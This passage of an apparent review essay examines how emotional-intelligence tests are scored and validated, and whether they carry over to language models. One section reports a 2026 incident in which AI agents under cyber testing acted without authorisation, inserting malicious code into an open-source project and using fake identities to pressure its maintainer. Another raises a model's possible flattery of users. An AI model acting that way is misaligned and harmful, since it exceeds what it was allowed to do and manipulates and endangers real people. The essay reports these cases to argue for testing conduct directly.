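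These results count against the strict typical-answer account, because the models missed the most common human answer to a question about ordinary life. They don't support the reasoning account either, which would require the models to be right where people are wrong. The models were probably further off than the raters. Rai and colleagues point out that people tend to overestimate how much others punish, so the raters' expectations may already have been too harsh, and the models' were harsher still. They suggest that training text contains more moral outrage than everyday restraint, which people seldom write about. That would also fit the models' mistakes about kissing in cinemas.

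A group can also have its own rules and show them openly. *SCENE* (2026) placed six models in simulated group chats with a local norm, such as formal or informal address. The more often Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saw others follow the norm before first breaking it, the less often they broke it afterwards. The other four models, all open-weight, showed no such relationship. The models complied much more often when the norm was informal address, but most people would use that in a group chat anyway, so the formal groups are the better test. The models corrected themselves after 80% of direct complaints but only 61% of mocking ones.

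### Facts about one person

If Alfonso is distraught that his unpleasant supervisor has gone, a model can recognize this only by letting facts about him override the usual answer. Knowing his age, gender and race would not help much. When Li and colleagues added these facts about the writers to their prompts, the models' typical F1 score stayed at 0.4. Such facts are weak evidence of how one person feels about one event, so this result isn't necessarily a failing.

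A person's own reasons are much more informative. *CAREBench* contains 1,000 people's accounts of recent emotional events, their explanations of what the events meant to them, and their ratings of the events. For 500 of these accounts, five observers also explained and rated the event after reading only the story. The researchers looked for cases in which the person and an observer rated the event on opposite sides of the midpoint, for example on how much control the person had. They gave models the story with the person's explanation, then replaced that explanation with the observer's, and checked whether the models' ratings moved in the same direction as the human ratings.

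The ratings of GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen 3.5 (9B) moved in the right direction on most appraisals, with moderate to strong correlations. The story stayed the same throughout, so a model that gave only the typical response to it could not have produced these changes. The ratings of EmoLLaMA, an older model tuned for emotional tasks, hardly changed.

The test is still fairly easy, because someone who explains that they could do nothing about an event has almost stated their rating for control. Supplying the person's reasons also improved the models' appraisal ratings much more reliably than their choice of emotion words. When the models had to write the reasons themselves, most got worse. GPT-5.2's F1 score for negative emotions fell by 0.10 and Claude's by 0.06, apparently in part because the models described feelings in exaggerated terms. So the stronger models can use a person's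 unusual reasons when someone supplies them, but are much worse at working them out from the story.

Without any such help, GPT-5.2 and Claude named people's negative emotions better than a typical observer did (0.63 and 0.64, against 0.56). They did worse on positive emotions (0.56 and 0.49, against 0.62), often missing that someone felt hopeful or grateful. Beating one observer on negative emotions isn't evidence that the models had insight into the individual, because the pooled answer of several observers would probably beat one observer too.

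### How many such items the tests contain

The SECEU and the consensus-keyed MSCEIT have no items on which the popular answer is wrong, because the group's answers determine the scoring key. The teamwork test has at most three such items among its 24 decisions.

For the tests that Schlegel and colleagues used, the average scores give only an upper limit on the number of items where a wrong option is more popular than the keyed one. Fewer than half of people can have chosen the keyed answer on such an item, so a test with *n* items and an average proportion correct of *m* must have fewer than 2*n*(1 − *m*) of them. The table shows this limit for the newer participants' scores, leaving out GECo Regulation, where people choose two answers per item.

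| Test | People's average | Most items that could have a popular wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| STEM, short form | 69% | 11 of 18 |
| STEU, short form | 63% | 14 of 19 |
| GEMOK-Blends | 68% | 12 of 20 |
| GECo Management | 54% | 18 of 20 |

The true numbers are probably much lower, because reaching these limits would require nearly everyone to get all the other items right. They could be zero on every test. Nobody seems to have published a count. The item results that Schlegel and colleagues posted would narrow the ranges considerably, but for the remaining items someone would have to check the original answer sheets to see which wrong option people chose.

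## What the scores show about people, and whether that carries over to models

Even a test with many items that the majority gets wrong would settle only what counts as a good answer. An employer who hires a counsellor because of a high score also assumes three things: that the counsellor would do about as well on different questions, that the score reflects skill with emotions more than vocabulary or a habit of agreeing, and that the counsellor will use that skill in sessions with clients. Psychologists call the case for such assumptions a validity argument. They check each assumption separately because a single false one can undermine the conclusion.

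In 2012 the psychometrician Maul examined the case for the MSCEIT and found problems at every step. The test's developers replied the same year.

### Whether better answers earn more points

Maul objected that consensus scoring suits word meanings better than emotions, because most people can misread a face. Someone who smiles for a camera moves the mouth but not the small muscles around the eyes, and most observers take the smile for happiness. Under consensus scoring, the few who notice the difference lose points.

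The close agreement between the expert and consensus keys doesn't answer this objection. Maul pointed out that the scores would agree closely even if the 21 experts were ordinary people picked at random. If 60% of the public choose an answer, a random group of 21 will usually give it between 40% and 80% of their votes, and over 141 items much of this sampling error averages out. The experts agreed with one another more than the public did on only three of the test's eight tasks. On the two tasks about using emotions to help thinking, they agreed less than the public did, which is not what we would expect from experts on that subject.

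*The validity of the MSCEIT* (Mayer, Salovey and Caruso, 2012) replied to Maul by defending the scoring, reanalysing the answers of the 5,000 people in the norm group, and collecting findings from four recent articles on how the test relates to others. *Casting the First Stone of Validity Standards* (MacCann, Matthews and Roberts, 2012) also defended the test, arguing that Maul's standards were unrealistically high. Maul answered that a test either measures something or doesn't, however other tests perform, and that the replies had still not explained why a more able person would choose the keyed answer. That complaint seems fair, and the veridical key of the MSCEIT 2 partly addresses it.

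Fiori, Antonietti and colleagues (2014), in *What Is the Ability Emotional Intelligence Test (MSCEIT) Good for?*, examined the items one by one, using answers from 729 French-speaking Belgians. They gave two points for the rating that most experts chose, one for a neighbouring rating and none for any other. They then fitted an item response model, which places people's ability and the items' difficulty on the same scale. According to their abstract, the people most likely to choose the keyed answer on most items were not the most able, which would mean that the scoring on those items favours less able people.

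Their detailed results support a milder conclusion. In their main model, the odds of choosing the keyed rating over a neighbouring one are

e<sup>*θ* − *δ*</sup>,

where *θ* is the person's ability and *δ* depends on the item. These odds rise with ability whatever the data look like. If able people avoided the keyed answer to an item, the model could show this only by fitting the item badly. It fitted 12 of the 141 items badly, and on six of those the trouble was that people's answers were more regular than expected. A more flexible model found 18 items that contributed almost nothing to measuring ability, but the publisher already leaves eight of those out of the scoring.

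The evidence that the test is too easy is much stronger. Most people chose the keyed answer, and people of average and high ability answered similarly. The test was most precise for people more than one standard deviation below the mean, roughly the lowest sixth. Fiori and colleagues therefore recommend it for clinical groups likely to have low emotional intelligence, and warn against using it to pick the best of several job applicants. Language models usually score above the human average, where the test distinguishes least between people.

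By their count, the most common rating was the lowest, meaning that the emotion was not present at all, on 43 of the 50 items about perceiving emotions in faces and pictures. Someone who always gave that rating without looking would match the most common answer on all 43. They also found that on 12 of the 141 items, people's points under the expert and consensus keys were unrelated or negatively related, so experts and the public evidently preferred different answers. With the expert key, a language model's answers to those 12 items could help show whether it follows the experts or the crowd, and would be more informative than its total score.

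### How much of a score is luck

A person who takes two equally good tests of the same ability will get somewhat different scores. Reliability is the share of the variation in people's scores that does not come from such chance differences. Researchers often estimate it with Cronbach's alpha, which is high when people who do well on some items also do well on the others.

The MSCEIT's manual reports a reliability of .93 for the whole test. Maul found that it was usually in the low .80s in independent studies, in the .60s and .70s for the four areas, and as low as .40 for single tasks. At a reliability of .70, on a scale with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, an examiner can be reasonably confident that a person differs from the average only if the person scores above 116 or below 84. Mayer, Salovey and Caruso replied that many of the published figures may be underestimates.

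The tests Schlegel and colleagues gave to people are shorter, and most are less reliable. The table shows each test's alpha and its correlations with the version ChatGPT-4 wrote, a vocabulary test and another ability EI test, in that order. Each row comes from a different sample of 90 to 97 people.

| Test | Alpha | ChatGPT-4's version | Vocabulary | Another EI test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM, short form | .48 | .35 | −.01 | .26 |
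| STEU, short form | .41 | .42 | .37 | .45 |
| GEMOK-Blends | .57 | .27 | .18 | .20 |
| GECo Regulation | .76 | .74 | .25 | .18 |
| GECo Management | .49 | .42 | .39 | .50 |

The short STEU has an alpha of .41, so a person's score has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. Someone who gets the average score of 63% could plausibly have a true level from 43% to 83%. By the usual formula for lengthening a test, the STEU would need about 110 items of the same kind, instead of 19, to reach a reliability of .80.

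Alpha can underestimate the reliability of a test of this sort because it assumes that all the items measure the same thing, and a person may know a lot about anger and little about pride. If ChatGPT-4's version of a test is equivalent to the original, the correlation between the two is a second estimate of reliability. But for four of the five tests, this correlation is no higher than alpha, apart from a trivial difference on the STEU.

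Low reliability makes these tests poor at ranking individuals, but it hardly affects a comparison of averages, because luck largely cancels out over 90 people. It therefore doesn't cast doubt on the finding that the models outscored people. But a person who scores as high as a model may be less skilled than their score implies, since some of the highest human scores are partly lucky.

### What else the scores reflect

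If an EI test measures skill with emotions, its scores should correlate more strongly with other signs of that skill than with anything else. In the table, GECo Regulation fails this check: it correlates at .25 with vocabulary and .18 with the STEM, another test of handling emotions. That difference could easily be chance in a sample of 95. The averages over the five tests fit the expected pattern better, at .24 with vocabulary and .32 with another EI test, but the gap is small.

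Unreliable tests can't correlate strongly with anything, so it helps to estimate what the correlations would be without measurement error. Dividing each correlation by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities gives a correlation with vocabulary of about .65 for the STEU, .62 for GECo Management and zero for the STEM. After a similar correction, Mayer and colleagues estimate that emotional intelligence typically correlates at around .60 with other broad abilities, such as verbal or spatial reasoning. They welcome this, since a kind of intelligence ought to be related to the other kinds. Before correction, according to a meta-analysis that Maul cites, the understanding part of the MSCEIT correlates at about .40 with crystallized intelligence (acquired knowledge such as vocabulary). The test's correlation with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems,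 is weak or absent.

Critics think the overlap is too large. Fiori and Antonakis, in *The ability model of emotional intelligence*, found that personality and general intelligence largely predict people's MSCEIT scores. Maul also cites a study in which the MSCEIT's questions about perceiving emotions had no correlation with two other tests of emotion perception, one using very brief facial expressions and the other tone of voice. That is more troubling than an overlap with vocabulary, because all three tests were meant to measure much the same thing.

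*Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* (Fontaine, Sekwena and colleagues, 2022) provides the best recent evidence in the tests' favour. Many EI tests ask people to rate each option, and some people agree with everything or favour the ends of the scale. Fontaine and colleagues separated these habits from ability in the answers of 2,303 people to the MSCEIT, STEU, STEM and a test of recognising emotions. As they predicted, people in all three samples who gave good options high ratings also gave bad options low ones, most clearly where an option was very good or very bad.

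However, they judged how good an option was by its average rating. A test that measured only how closely people share the common view would produce the same pattern, so the finding shows that the answers are consistent with one another but doesn't explain why.

### From knowing to doing, in people

In *Emotional Intelligence*, the management researcher Antonakis (2015) compares EI tests with tests of general intelligence. Scores on general intelligence tests correlate at about .70 with job performance, after corrections for measurement error and for the narrow range of people who get hired. He says this means that 85% of people above the median in intelligence are also above the median in job performance. That conversion suits outcomes with only two values. If both measures follow a bell curve, the figure is 75%, which is still high.

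Antonakis quotes a 2004 meta-analysis which found that emotional intelligence did not improve predictions of performance once intelligence was known. Another, from 2010, found that ability tests had "only a modicum of incremental validity" over intelligence and personality, and Antonakis thinks even this was generous because the researchers used too low a figure for intelligence. He also reports no meta-analytic evidence that emotional intelligence matters for leadership once personality is taken into account. Mayer and colleagues disagree, and cite studies in which emotional intelligence improves predictions of grades, job performance, relationships and psychological health.

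The two sides may differ more in tone than in their findings. A large study can detect a modicum of improvement that is too small to help anyone choose between two applicants. In Maul's review, the MSCEIT's correlations with outcomes such as life satisfaction and good relationships were generally below .30. At .30, about 60% of people with above-median scores also have above-median outcomes, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. Antonakis quotes the test's publisher as attributing "one-quarter to nearly one-half of all job success" to emotional intelligence. If that means a share of the variation between people, the correlations would have to be .50 to .70.

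He also argues that the links are weak because the tests measure what people know about emotions, while in real life people have to act on that knowledge quickly, often while upset. Surbhi may know that he should talk to his new colleagues and still be too shy to do it. Greater sensitivity can even be a handicap, for example for a manager who has to dismiss someone. Antonakis wrote that no existing test predicted how people use emotional ability in real life. That was an overstatement if the small correlations above count, but a test score is clearly weak evidence of how a particular person will behave.

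### What researchers would have to show again for models

In people, test answers are weakly linked to conduct, and the link has a plausible cause. A child who sees how friends react to teasing learns what people usually feel and also gets practice at comforting them. Because the same experience produces both the answers and the skill, a person's answers are some evidence of their skill, and agreeing with the consensus can be a sign of ability.

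Vocabulary tests work in a similar way. People who know many rare words have usually read a lot and worked out meanings from context, so their vocabulary is some evidence of how well they reason. A dictionary contains all the words but can't reason. Language models are much more capable than dictionaries, but they too acquire answers differently from people. Preference training gives them a kind of practice by rewarding their replies in conversation, but raters can judge only whether a reply seems helpful and rarely learn whether it helped someone with a real problem.

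In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025) argue that it is a mistake to interpret a model's score as a measure of a human trait unless someone has shown that the test measures the same thing in models and people. They compare this mistake to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm and concluding from a reading of zero that the robot has died.

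The condition they want researchers to test is called measurement invariance. For an answer *X*, an ability *ξ* and a group *g*, it requires

*F*(*X* | *ξ*, *g*) = *F*(*X* | *ξ*),

where *F* gives the probabilities of the possible answers. In other words, once we know how able a test taker is, learning whether it is a person or a model should not change our expectations about any item. A person and a model with the same ability would then find the same items hard.

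On the teamwork test that Mittelstädt and colleagues gave to chatbots, how easy a decision was for the applicants had no relation to how easy it was for Claude. Claude always got one of the applicants' hardest decisions right and always missed four that most of them got right. A person skilled enough for the hard decision would rarely miss all four easier ones. On the five tests that Schlegel and colleagues used, people's success was only moderately related to the models' success. Neither result is a formal test of invariance, and the first concerns a single model, but both suggest that a model and a person who each score 80% don't have the same mix of strengths.

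A formal test would need a proper sample of models, and it isn't clear what would count as one. Sühr and colleagues note that one public leaderboard lists about 4,500 models, many of them built from a few originals. Researchers also haven't agreed on whether to treat one model as an individual or as a population that can play many characters.

One reply is that a buyer may not care about traits. If a hotel wants software to label the emotion in guests' complaints, a test made of such complaints samples the work itself, and a high score is useful even if the software has nothing like human emotional intelligence. This seems right if the items really resemble the work. But the reply doesn't justify inferring from a multiple-choice score that a model will comfort a grieving guest well. Sühr and colleagues accept a related defence, that benchmarks can rank models reliably, but only for models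 trained on the same data. They don't think it applies to comparisons between models and people.

Schlegel and colleagues give a reason why acting on what one knows might be easier for models than for people. People often know the right response but don't give it because they are tired, in a bad mood or busy with something else. A model, they argue, can perform at its best in every interaction. Models do lack some of the causes of human failure, including Surbhi's shyness, but they may fail for other reasons. Sühr and colleagues mention a case in which a Wyoming judge sanctioned three lawyers for citing cases that an AI system had invented. A person who knows enough law to pass the bar exam would hardly ever make up a precedent by accident, so the exam doesn't need to test for it. An EI test could similarly leave out failures that almost never occur in people.

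### Is predicting the consensus a social ability?

There is a good argument that these demands are too strict, because much of social competence consists of knowing what most people would feel, expect or approve of. A visitor to a foreign country who knew the local norms as well as GPT-4.5 knew American ones in the study by Strimling and colleagues would avoid many embarrassments. In matters of etiquette, shared expectations largely determine what is correct. Laughing at a funeral, for example, is rude largely because people there consider it rude. The psychologist O'Sullivan suggested in 2007 that sharing one's group's perceptions of emotion may predict social success whether or not those perceptions are correct. If so, scores based on a consensus key with mistakes would still measure something useful.

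Knowing the typical reaction also helps with people who are not typical. Suppose that nine in ten people in Alfonso's position would be relieved and one in ten sad. With no other information, "relief" is the best answer, and no amount of insight can improve on it. Now suppose that Alfonso is crying, and that crying is 15 times as common among the sad as among the relieved. The odds that he is sad become

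(1/9) × 15 = 1.67,

or a probability of about 63%. An observer who knew only the usual reaction would still say relief. One who went by the tears alone, as if both feelings were equally common to begin with, would be 94% sure of sadness, which is too confident. The best judgment needs both the usual reaction and the tears.

Predicting the consensus is therefore a social ability in its own right and part of a better one. A short stem tests mainly this prediction, because it seldom contains a detail like Alfonso's tears. When a person scores well, we can reasonably guess that they would also notice the tears, since people who learn about others from experience usually learn to do both. We can't assume the same of a model, given the mixed results with altered stories and with individuals' own accounts.

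The argument is also weaker for questions about what works than for questions about what people expect. Most people may approve of taking a crying colleague for coffee, but their approval doesn't make it the best thing to do when a meeting starts in ten minutes. The ability also has no particular connection with good conduct, since a successful con artist has to know very well what most people will feel and believe.

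### Whether scores predict what models do

There is little direct evidence on whether emotional intelligence scores predict how models behave. In the study by Lv and colleagues, test scores did not predict how well nine models handled conversations, but one of those models was also the judge. The most thorough study of the general question uses different tests. In *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models published questionnaires on sexism, racism and moral values, then looked for the same attitudes in ordinary tasks. The models wrote reference letters for men and women, recommended neighbourhoods to Black and white people who were moving house, and gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

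The questionnaires worked well by some standards, but the scores did not predict how models behaved. Models that scored higher on sexism tended to score higher on racism (a correlation of .47), as people do, and two other expected relationships also appeared. The correlations between scores and behaviour in the tasks were weakly positive at best, and negative for sexism and racism, so models with better scores on those two tended to behave worse. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score, but its letters for women emphasised qualities such as warmth and generosity, which can count against a candidate.

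The answers also depended on the order of the options, which shouldn't matter. When Jung and colleagues reversed that order, one small model kept the same answer only 19% of the time on the sexism questionnaire.

With so few models, only correlations beyond about ±.50 are clearly different from zero, so some of these results may be noise, including the reassuring .47. Each questionnaire also had only one matching task. The questions were about attitudes on sensitive topics, which models may have learned to answer carefully. Models aren't trained to be guarded about the scenarios in EI tests, so an EI test may well predict behaviour better. But the study does show that models' scores on a set of tests can correlate with one another much as people's do, yet fail to predict what the models do. Correlations between tests make up much of the validity evidence for EI tests in people.

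A case from 2026 shows why researchers need to check conduct directly. On 28 July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a test of models' hacking skills. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute had given them access to the open internet and switched off some safety filters. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* that agents tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created fake online identities to pressure its maintainer into approving it.

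In October, AISI published an analysis of why one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, had pursued the attack. If a written test had asked whether such an attack would be harmful, the model could have said yes, earned full marks and still carried out the attack, much as people do things they would condemn if asked.

The setting was unusual, and the exercise tested hacking skills, not emotional ones. But the fake identities were a social tactic, which relies on a maintainer being more likely to give in when several people seem to want the same thing. Knowing how people usually respond to pressure makes it easier to pressure them, so a high EI score would have been no reassurance.

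## Building and reporting social-competence tests for AI

Researchers need to publish a few figures alongside a written test's total score to show whether a model can do more than give the usual answers. Even then, the test can't show how the model will treat a software maintainer or a client.

| Figure to report | What a reader can judge from it |
|---|---|
| Kind of key, and who set it | Whether an unpopular answer can ever earn credit |
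| Modal-answer baseline, and whose answers it uses | How high popular answers alone would score |
| Options-only score | How much of the score depends on the situation |
| Share of altered pairs with both versions right | Whether the answer changes when the decisive fact does |
| Separate scores for items where the most popular answer is and isn't the keyed one | Whether the model is right when the crowd is wrong |

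The options-only score is easiest to interpret as the share of a model's advantage over guessing that survives without the stems,

(*O* − *g*) / (*F* − *g*),

where *O* is the options-only score, *F* the full score and *g* the score from guessing. A model that gets 81% with the stems and 50% without them, on items with five options, keeps about half its advantage.

### Two models with the same total

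Suppose a test has 100 items, and the most popular answer matches the answer key on 80 of them.

| Test taker | 80 items where the crowd is right | 20 items where the crowd is wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 78 | 3 | 81 |
| Model B | 66 | 15 | 81 |
| Always the modal answer | 80 | 0 | 80 |

Both models beat the modal-answer baseline by one point. Model A's results are nearly what popular answers would produce. Model B correctly answers 75% of the items the crowd gets wrong, but misses 14 that the crowd gets right.

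Which model is better depends on how often the usual answer is wrong on the job. If that happens in a share *r* of cases, and the models do as well at work as on the test, their success rates are

A: 0.975(1 − *r*) + 0.15*r*  
B: 0.825(1 − *r*) + 0.75*r*.

A and B are right equally often at *r* = 0.2, the share of unusual reactions on the test. At a hotel desk where only 5% of guests react unusually, A is right 93% of the time and B 82%. If half of a counsellor's clients react unusually, A drops to 56% and B to 79%.

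Twenty items give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. The 95% confidence interval runs from 53% to 89% for B's 15 out of 20, and from 5% to 36% for A's 3 out of 20. The intervals don't overlap, so the difference between these two models is unlikely to be luck, though a difference of 12 against 8 easily could be. To measure a success rate of 75% to within ten points, a researcher would need about 70 such items, more than most existing tests have in total.

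Researchers also have to determine which items belong in the smaller group. Suppose that 45% of the public would choose the keyed answer and 35% a particular wrong one. In a sample of 100 people, the wrong answer will be more popular about one time in eight, which puts the item in the wrong group. With 400 people, this happens about 1% of the time. Items whose top two answers are close in popularity are best reported separately.

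The 20 items also need the best evidence for their keys. If a key contradicts the crowd and is wrong, Model A loses a point for a correct answer. Test authors should publish their reason for each of these keys, such as a study of what happened when people tried the recommended action. They should also keep some of the items private, since a model that has read the published reasons could repeat them.

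### Scoring a predicted distribution

On some questions people disagree and nobody is wrong. A researcher can still test whether a model knows how the answers divide. If *p*<sub>j</sub> is the share of people who choose option *j* and *q*<sub>j</sub> is the share the model predicts, a simple score is

1 − ½ Σ |*p*<sub>j</sub> − *q*<sub>j</sub>|,

which is 1 for a perfect prediction and 0 when the two distributions have nothing in common.

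For Barchard and Russell's hypothetical face (5% happy, 60% sad, 20% scared and 15% angry), a model that assigns 100% to "sad" scores 0.60, and a model that predicts 10%, 50%, 25% and 15% scores 0.90. Mode scoring would give both models full marks.

The result depends on whether the researcher gets the model's prediction by asking for percentages, sampling its answer many times, or reading the probability it gives to each option. This choice made a large difference in the survey experiment by Jang and colleagues, so a report should name the method.

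An earlier version of Nguyen, Watts and Whiting's common-sense study, *Empirically evaluating commonsense intelligence in large language models with large-scale human judgments* (2025), used the probabilities that models assigned to answers. In the human sample, 86% of people agreed with the statement "Experience is imperative to run a country", and 95% thought that others would. GPT-3.5 assigned a 95% probability to agreeing, fairly close to the human figure, but only 40% to others agreeing.

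Newer models were not always better at judging how widely people share a view. Across all the statements, GPT-3.5's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.33, and those of the later GPT-4o at 0.13. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that training on instructions and human preferences pushes the models' probabilities towards 0 or 1. These models are now old, but Jang and colleagues found a similar narrowing in OLMo-2.

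The best model's correlation of 0.43 is further from the maximum than the 0.60 correlation between two halves of the human sample suggests. Both halves contain sampling error, which a perfect model would not have, so a model could exceed 0.60. By the usual formulas, the full sample's scores have a reliability of 2 × 0.60 / 1.60, or 0.75, and a perfect model would correlate with them at √0.75, or about 0.87.

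Sampling error limits the simpler score too. If only 25 people had labelled the face, a model that gave the public's true shares would score about 0.88 on average. With 400 people, it would average about 0.97. A reader who isn't told this might take 0.88 for a mediocre result.

Even a perfect score on a consensus-scored test shows only that a model can predict how people answer, so the score is most useful when reported with the model's own answers to the same items.

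### Free written answers

Fixed answer options can show a model a response it would never have generated itself. In a free-response test, the model writes its own reply, and somebody has to mark it.

One scenario from Lv and colleagues concerns a woman who cooks a candlelit anniversary dinner. Her husband comes home at ten without a gift, though the week before he had reminded a colleague about his wife's birthday. A formulaic reply says she must be very sad and suggests talking to him. The reply they prefer mentions the colleague's wife, the detail that makes the husband's lapse worse than ordinary forgetfulness. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged the woman's feelings and then offered communication frameworks and a list of options.

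To score such replies, they had a judge model compare them in pairs and turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess. On the usual scale, a model rated *d* points above another should win a share

1 / (1 + 10<sup>−*d*/400</sup>)

of their comparisons, so a lead of 100 points means winning 64%. The researchers hid the models' names, compared each pair in both orders, and required longer replies to be clearly better. An English reply somewhat over 300 words needed a one-level advantage just to draw. GPT-5 won only 1.4% of its English comparisons with Kimi K2, leaving out draws.

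Gemini 2.5 Pro was chosen as the judge after several models were compared with ratings from professional counsellors. It was the most stable, and it gave lower scores to replies that were correct but formulaic. This is a sensible way to choose a judge, although Gemini was also one of the models being tested. Training a model to score well with this judge will probably produce replies that mention more details, whether or not the details help.

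A researcher could avoid judging quality by writing two versions of the scenario, one in which the husband remembered the colleague's wife's birthday and one in which he forgets everyone's. Readers who see only the two replies then guess which reply belongs to which version. If they are right no more than 50% of the time, the model's replies didn't depend on the fact that changed. A model could pass just by repeating the fact, so a second test would be needed to judge whether the reply is any good.

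### Simulated conversations

Testing whether a model notices that its first attempt went badly takes a conversation, not just a single reply. Conversations with people are expensive, so researchers often use a second model to play the other person.

SOTOPIA, a 2023 test environment, puts two characters in a scene and gives each a private goal, such as getting a good price. A model plays each character, and people or a judge model rate the conversation on seven dimensions, including whether the character reached its goal, kept its secrets and preserved the relationship. GPT-4's ratings agreed with people's best on reaching the goal, which makes sense because a judge can usually see from the transcript whether a deal was made. They agreed less well on matters such as following social rules, which is a drawback in a test of social skill.

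Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Sentient Agent as a Judge*, measure how the other person feels. In their method, called SAGE, a model plays a user with a personality, a problem, a stated goal and a hidden intention. One user wants only to complain, while another wants help with a moral dilemma. After each reply the simulated user updates an emotion score,

*e*<sub>t</sub> = *f*(*S*, *c*<sub>t−1</sub>, *e*<sub>t−1</sub>),

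where *S* is the user's description, *c*<sub>t−1</sub> the conversation so far and *e*<sub>t−1</sub> the previous score. The function *f* is a series of questions that the simulating model answers about how the user would react. The tested model's result is the final score, averaged over 100 conversations.

A March 2025 version of GPT-4o came first with 79.9, while the August 2024 version scored 31.8. The newer version may have become much better at support, or it may have learned to tell people what they want to hear. Flattery also cheers people up, so an emotion score alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

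The hidden intentions are a strength because no single style suits every user. Pairing users who have the same problem and opening message but different intentions would strengthen the test further. A model would get credit only for helping both users, so it would have to find out what each one wanted.

SAGE's emotion scores correlate at 0.82 with ratings on a questionnaire about how well a counsellor relates to a client, but this is weaker evidence that the scores are valid than it seems. DeepSeek-V3 played the users, wrote their private thoughts and then filled in the questionnaire from those thoughts, so the correlation mostly shows that DeepSeek-V3's two sets of scores are consistent. When Zhang and colleagues used other models as the simulated user, the rankings correlated at 0.84 or more, which shows that scores from different models are consistent too.

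Four people also judged whether the user's emotion should rise or fall at 100 points in the conversations. SAGE matched the majority 90% of the time and the average annotator 85%, while the annotators matched each other only 78.5% of the time. At that level of agreement on a two-answer question, someone who always gave the more common answer would match a random person 79% to 88% of the time. SAGE's 85% is within that range, so its users react about as typically as possible. The annotators were outsiders reading a description, so their answers can't show how a real person with that problem would have felt.

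EQ-Bench has also moved from fixed ratings to conversation. Its third version, from 2025, has 45 scenarios, most of which run for three turns. They include conflicts at work and between a parent and child. The other person's lines are mostly written in advance, so they don't depend on what the model says. Before each reply in the role-plays, the model has to write what it and the others are thinking and feeling.

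Claude Sonnet 3.7 is the default judge and compares transcripts on eight criteria, including empathy, depth of insight, and whether the reply supports or challenges the person as the scene requires. The last criterion helps guard against flattery. EQ-Bench's documentation also describes a cheaper method, in which the judge marks each transcript out of 20 on several criteria, but this separates the best models less well than the comparisons do. The documentation lists reliance on a single, possibly biased judge model as a limitation.

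### How judges bring the consensus back

Replacing an answer key with judges doesn't remove the problem of typical answers. Suppose that 60% of people who complain about their boss want comfort and 40% want advice. Model C always comforts. Model D tries to work out what each person wants and succeeds 80% of the time. If the people who complained marked the answers, D would score 80% and C 60%. But if the judges are outsiders who go by what most people want, C never loses a comparison, because the judges prefer comfort whenever D gives advice, even to people who want it.

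Good judges would notice the clues that D noticed. But if test authors could rely on judges to do that, they wouldn't have needed to worry about expert keys either.

Adding more judge models helps only if their mistakes differ. In *EigenBench* (2026), a method for measuring values, models judge one another on traits such as kindness. The method gives more weight to models that the others rate highly, on the theory that kinder models are better judges of kindness. If *T*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of its trust that model *i* gives to model *j*, the final weights *t* satisfy

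*t*<sub>j</sub> = Σ<sub>i</sub> *t*<sub>i</sub> *T*<sub>ij</sub>.

This method is close to cultural consensus theory and has the same weakness, which is that it can make a shared mistake more influential. Suppose four of five models share a mistaken idea of kindness. Each of the four gives 23% of its trust to each model in that group, including itself, and 8% to the fifth. The fifth keeps 40% and gives 15% to each of the others. The fifth then ends up with 12% of the weight, and the four mistaken models have 88%, instead of the 80% they would have if all five counted equally.

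Judge models can also disagree with the people they stand in for. RP-Bench, a community project on role-play, compared judge models' rankings of 20 models with 2,013 user votes and found correlations between −0.31 and −0.07. With only 20 models, these are hard to distinguish from zero, and users may vote for an entertaining partner over one that follows the rules. Still, the judges' rankings clearly couldn't replace the users' votes. The project also found that the order in which a judge saw two transcripts affected the result, so comparing them in only one order wasn't reliable.

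### Asking the person in the conversation

The company Pareto, which helped build AttuneBench, argues in *Introducing AttuneBench* that only the person in a conversation knows what they felt and what reply they wanted. For the benchmark, 11 American adults had 200 conversations with language models on assigned topics such as money or friends. They marked changes in their mood and recorded what the model did and what they would have preferred. For each turn, they then compared three replies: the original, one the model wrote after learning their preferences, and one they wrote themselves.

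Of the models tested on *AttuneBench*, Claude Opus 4.7 predicted these choices best. Given two replies, it picked the preferred one 64.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For five of the 11 models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, rankings of the three replies were on average slightly negatively correlated with the actual preferences. Three outsiders who read seven of the conversations in a small trial also found the task difficult, scoring between 50% and 72%.

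A judge model, Mistral Large, also rated replies the tested models wrote themselves. Its ratings correlated at no more than 0.25 with any of the measures based on participants' reports. When models also wrote out their reasoning, the judge rated three of them higher, but they got no better at predicting which replies people preferred. A developer who relied on the judge would have seen progress that didn't appear in the participants' reports.

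Models also did little better when given a participant's mood and psychological profile. They may have been predicting what people generally want. But the profiles came from questionnaires on topics like personality, sleep and anxiety, and may not help much in predicting the reply someone wants on a given day. These results come from only 25 conversations, according to AttuneBench's leaderboard.

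An average score can hide which people's emotions a model tracks worst. Five of the 11 participants had a mental health diagnosis, and all 11 models tracked their emotions less well, with an average score of 0.20 compared with 0.31 for the others. With so few participants, one or two of them may account for the difference, or the list of emotion words may not have suited the five with a diagnosis. The difference is still a good reason to report results by group.

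Participants' reports are also flawed, because people may prefer a reply that does them no good. Someone who has quarrelled with a sister may like hearing that the sister was entirely to blame. A later outcome, such as whether the two are speaking after a month, better measures whether the advice worked.

To measure outcomes, researchers could assign people at random to one of two systems and follow up with them some weeks later. If 60% of people resolve their quarrel with one system and 65% with the other, a study needs about 1,500 people per system to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the rates are 60% and 70%, it needs about 350 per system. Developers with millions of users could run such studies, with consent, more easily than most psychologists. But the method doesn't suit rare disasters such as suicide, which call for safeguards before release.

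### What developers report

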